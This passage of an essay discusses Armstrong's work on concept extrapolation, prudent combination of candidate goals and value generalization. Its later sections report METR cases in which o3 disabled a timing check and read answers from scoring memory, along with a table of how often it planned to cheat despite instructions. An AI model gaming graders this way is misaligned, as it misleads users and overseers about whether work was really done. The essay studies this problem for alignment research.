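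ACE's single bit of human feedback has a different limitation, which is that it must come from someone who already knows the answer. The method should still transfer quite well from the moved coin to the tampered detectors. An AI could show its designers one picture of clean air with a high reading and another of polluted air with a low reading, and they would know at once which they wanted. It could also ask someone to label a white cat. But if Homer had to choose between a picture of a respected liar and one of an honest outcast, his choice would settle what the AI did next without revealing what "honour" had meant all along, and another Greek might choose differently. Armstrong and his colleagues hope that agents will eventually choose between the candidates themselves.

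Prudence, which means doing reasonably well on every candidate, applies to more of these failures than any other remedy, because it doesn't require knowing which candidate is right. One version that Armstrong mentioned to Filan adds up the logarithms of the values. Suppose an AI has ten hours to divide between improving people's reputation and improving their integrity, and each hour adds one point. The simple average is 5 however the AI divides the time, so an AI maximising that average might ignore integrity altogether. Adding logarithms favours the split with the largest product, so five hours on each (5 × 5 = 25) beats nine and one (9 × 1 = 9).

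The same approach suits several other cases. An AI that aims for both low readings and low carbon dioxide has a reason to clean the air, since tampering would achieve only the first. An agent unsure which of two totals for rest mass to preserve can keep fast-moving lumps of clay from colliding, which keeps both constant. These cases come from different columns of the table, so they are some of the best evidence for a shared remedy, though they are only thought experiments so far. When Armstrong's group tested the approach in CoinRun, the prudent agent did better than the standard agent but worse than the one that got an answer.

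Prudence fails when the candidates are opposites. Armstrong pointed out that a wish for human flourishing is easy to combine with a wish for paperclips, but very hard to combine with a wish for suffering. The Croatian who had to vote on independence couldn't vote prudently either, and the classifier with the white cat must choose a label or refuse to answer. Prudence also protects only the candidates on the list, so an AI that balances reputation against integrity will give no weight to a third meaning of honour it never considered. Armstrong regards the conservative combination of candidates as a placeholder and thinks finding the right candidate is one of the bigger challenges.

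None of these methods would help the judges at the pumpkin fair. Armstrong also hopes for a separate fix for wireheading. He told Filan there was about a 40 per cent chance that a formula could define wireheading clearly enough to set it aside without looking much into human values. If he found one, he would add it by hand to his method of value extrapolation. That would be sensible, but it would mean that one of the failures had needed its own remedy.

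### Would a good scientist correct its own goal?

A reader of Armstrong's 2023 announcement argued that sufficiently capable AIs will solve the problem themselves. On this view, an AI becomes extremely dangerous when it can do science and engineering well enough to improve itself. To do science, it must notice when its concepts stop working, form rival hypotheses and test them. When such an AI first saw a coin in the middle of a level, it would realize that its evidence fitted two goals equally well. It would give them roughly equal probability, then investigate by trying each or asking a human. An AI that couldn't do this would be a poor scientist and therefore much less dangerous, unless it was superhuman at persuasion or somebody gave it control of weapons.

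The reader had set out a longer version in *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner*. It points out that scientists use different models for particles, chemicals, organisms and economies, each with a limited range, and that a scientist who can't tell when a model is being used outside its range will make bad predictions. It concludes that alignment researchers who worry about unfamiliar inputs are often working on a special case of a general scientific skill, which developers will have to build anyway.

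This is a good argument that capable AIs will notice splintering. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* gives a reason to expect that they will also have the right candidates. Developers first train current AIs on vast amounts of human writing, so the models learn early what people mean by words such as "honesty" and "helpfulness". A language model playing CoinRun would presumably know about coins, unlike a network trained only on the game.

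Once an AI has noticed two possible goals, it can be hard to find out which is right. A scientist can test whether light bends in water by shining a beam into it, but the agent in Armstrong's version of CoinRun gets no reward in the new levels. It could fetch the coin a thousand times and run to the right a thousand times without learning which its designers wanted. Of the two experiments the reader suggested, only asking a human would work. For honour, even that might show only that, say, 60 per cent of people choose reputation and 40 per cent choose integrity. The AI would still have to decide what to do about the 40 per cent, even though the survey was accurate.

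The argument also assumes that the AI wants to find out what its instructions mean. *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner* explicitly considers only value learners, AIs that try to find out what people prefer and act on their best current understanding of it. Such an AI has an excellent reason to resolve an ambiguity in its instructions. For a science-capable AI with a fixed goal written by humans, the essay confidently predicts doom. Its argument that a value learner would keep improving its understanding of what people want therefore applies only after somebody has built one, and building one requires solving much of the problem that scientific ability was supposed to solve.

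An AI with some other goal could discover the ambiguity and treat it as a fact about its designers. If the CoinRun agent had learned the goal of reaching the right-hand end, a better understanding of the game might lead it to conclude that the researchers preferred the coin. That conclusion would give it no reason to turn back for the coin, because its own goal would be unchanged.

Some evidence suggests that language models behave this way. In one of METR's tasks, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. It wrote one that found the correct answer in the scoring system's memory and returned it, after disabling the mechanism that would have timed the program properly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

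On another task, METR tried adding instructions and ran the model 20 times with each version of the prompt. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the results:

| Addition to the prompt | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

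With 20 runs each, these differences are too small to show that any of the instructions helped or made matters worse. But o3 still planned to cheat in most runs where the instructions ruled it out.

This evidence is limited because an answer given after the fact shows that o3 could recognize cheating, but doesn't prove that it considered the user's wishes while planning. On some other tasks, it reliably thought that its hacks were what the user wanted. METR also raises the possibility that models see such tests as games in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. o3 is also an old model by now, and Rogero reports mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more often, though they cheat in more sophisticated ways. He also describes a July 2026 experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive AI, taught o3 that the grading program rewarded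 something different from what the humans wanted. As training progressed, o3 increasingly favoured the grading program.

In these cases the score had diverged from what the user intended, and the model could tell the difference. Armstrong told Filan that if an AI is hesitating between videos of happy people and actual happy people, most of the problem is already solved. That is plausible for an AI that is hesitating, because its designers can tell it which one they meant or make it cautious, but o3 could identify the intended goal and still pursued the score.

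Designers can try to build in the missing motive. In *Value generalisation value correction*, Armstrong describes an agent that realizes its reward function is probably wrong and acts to correct it. He calls value generalization "necessary and almost sufficient" for alignment. "Almost sufficient" is easy to believe if value generalization includes getting the AI to adopt the corrected goal, but then it includes the hardest part of inner alignment. If it means only working out how a human goal extends to new situations, an AI could do it well and still cheat, as o3's answers show.
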